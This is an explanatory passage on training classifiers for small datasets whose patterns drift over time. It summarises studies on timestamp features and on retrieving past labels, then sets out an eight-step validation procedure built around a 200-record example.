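Another option is to let the network use each record's timestamp. Cai and Ye tried adding the raw timestamp as an input, which lowered performance by 0.05% on average. Encoding it as yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles with an optional trend raised performance by 0.54%. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), they instead use the timestamp to rescale each input, because a salary that was high ten years ago may be ordinary now. They also warn that having few records at each point in time makes such models likely to overfit short-lived patterns, which applies strongly to a dataset of 200 records.

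### Looking up past labels

A network can also adapt to change without retraining if its input includes recent labelled examples. In *Learning to Query History*, Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026) train a network to search a store of past records, retrieve a few and use them to classify a new one. The store keeps growing after training ends, so the predictions can change as new labels arrive while the weights stay fixed.

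In a synthetic test, the boundary between two classes rotated steadily, and the networks trained only on the first half of the period. A network that retrieved 16 of 128 past records lost less accuracy in the second half than one that saw only the current input.

The researchers also used Amazon electronics reviews. They trained on reviews from before 2014 and found that performance did not decline significantly on later ones, so they changed the labeling rule. Ratings above three stars counted as positive before 2014, and ratings above one star counted as positive afterwards. Retrieving four past labels made the network more accurate on the later reviews. Retrieving full examples, with both text and labels, gave no improvement over an ordinary classifier.

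This is weak evidence about natural drift, because the change was artificial and also made positive labels more common. Labels alone could help by revealing the new class frequencies. The system also needed careful tuning. Early in training the classifier tended not to use what it retrieved, so the researchers removed its direct access to the input 90% of the time. They used 100,000 training examples and a separate store of 1.9 million.

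A dataset of 200 records is too small for a method that complex, but it can support a simpler version that uses the share of B's among the last 20 known labels as an extra input. The standard error of this share is about 11 percentage points, so it would reveal a change from 40% to 80% much sooner than one from 40% to 50%. It must include only labels that would have been known at the time, which rules out the four most recent ones for the five-day price label.

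### A procedure for a small, drifting dataset

None of the studies above tests a complete procedure on a few hundred drifting records. The procedure below combines their results with the arithmetic of small samples, using the 200 records as an example.

1. Set aside the last 30 records for a single final test. Divide the rest into three forward rounds, with a gap wherever labels overlap.
2. In each round, calculate the loss and accuracy of two constants, one based on all the training labels and one based on the most recent 50.
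3. Fit a logistic regression with a light penalty in each round, once with equal weights and once with exponential weights. With so few records, try only two or three half-lives.
4. Train the network with at least five seeds per round, and don't allow early stopping before a fixed minimum number of updates. Set the minimum from the training loss, which should have had time to fall clearly below the label entropy. If it never does, look for stalled training or too strong a penalty before changing the stopping rule.
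5. Save the validation loss, the adjusted loss, AUC and the number of predictions of each class at regular intervals. Choose the number of updates with the lowest adjusted loss, averaged over all rounds and seeds. If AUC points to a very different number, the validation data can't settle the choice, and the smaller number is safer against memorisation.
6. Keep the network only if it beats the constants and the logistic regression in most rounds, by more than the results vary between seeds. Fifteen runs on three periods are not 15 independent tests, because the five seeds in a round share the same records.
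7. Train the chosen model again on the first 170 records, with several seeds if it is a network, and average their probabilities. Choose any new threshold from the validation predictions, not from the test records.
8. Run the final test once, and report the counts of predicted labels and the results of the constants and the simple model alongside the network's.

If the constant predictor performs best at step 6, using it is legitimate. Its probabilities should then follow the recent class frequencies, and its users should know that it makes the same prediction for every record.
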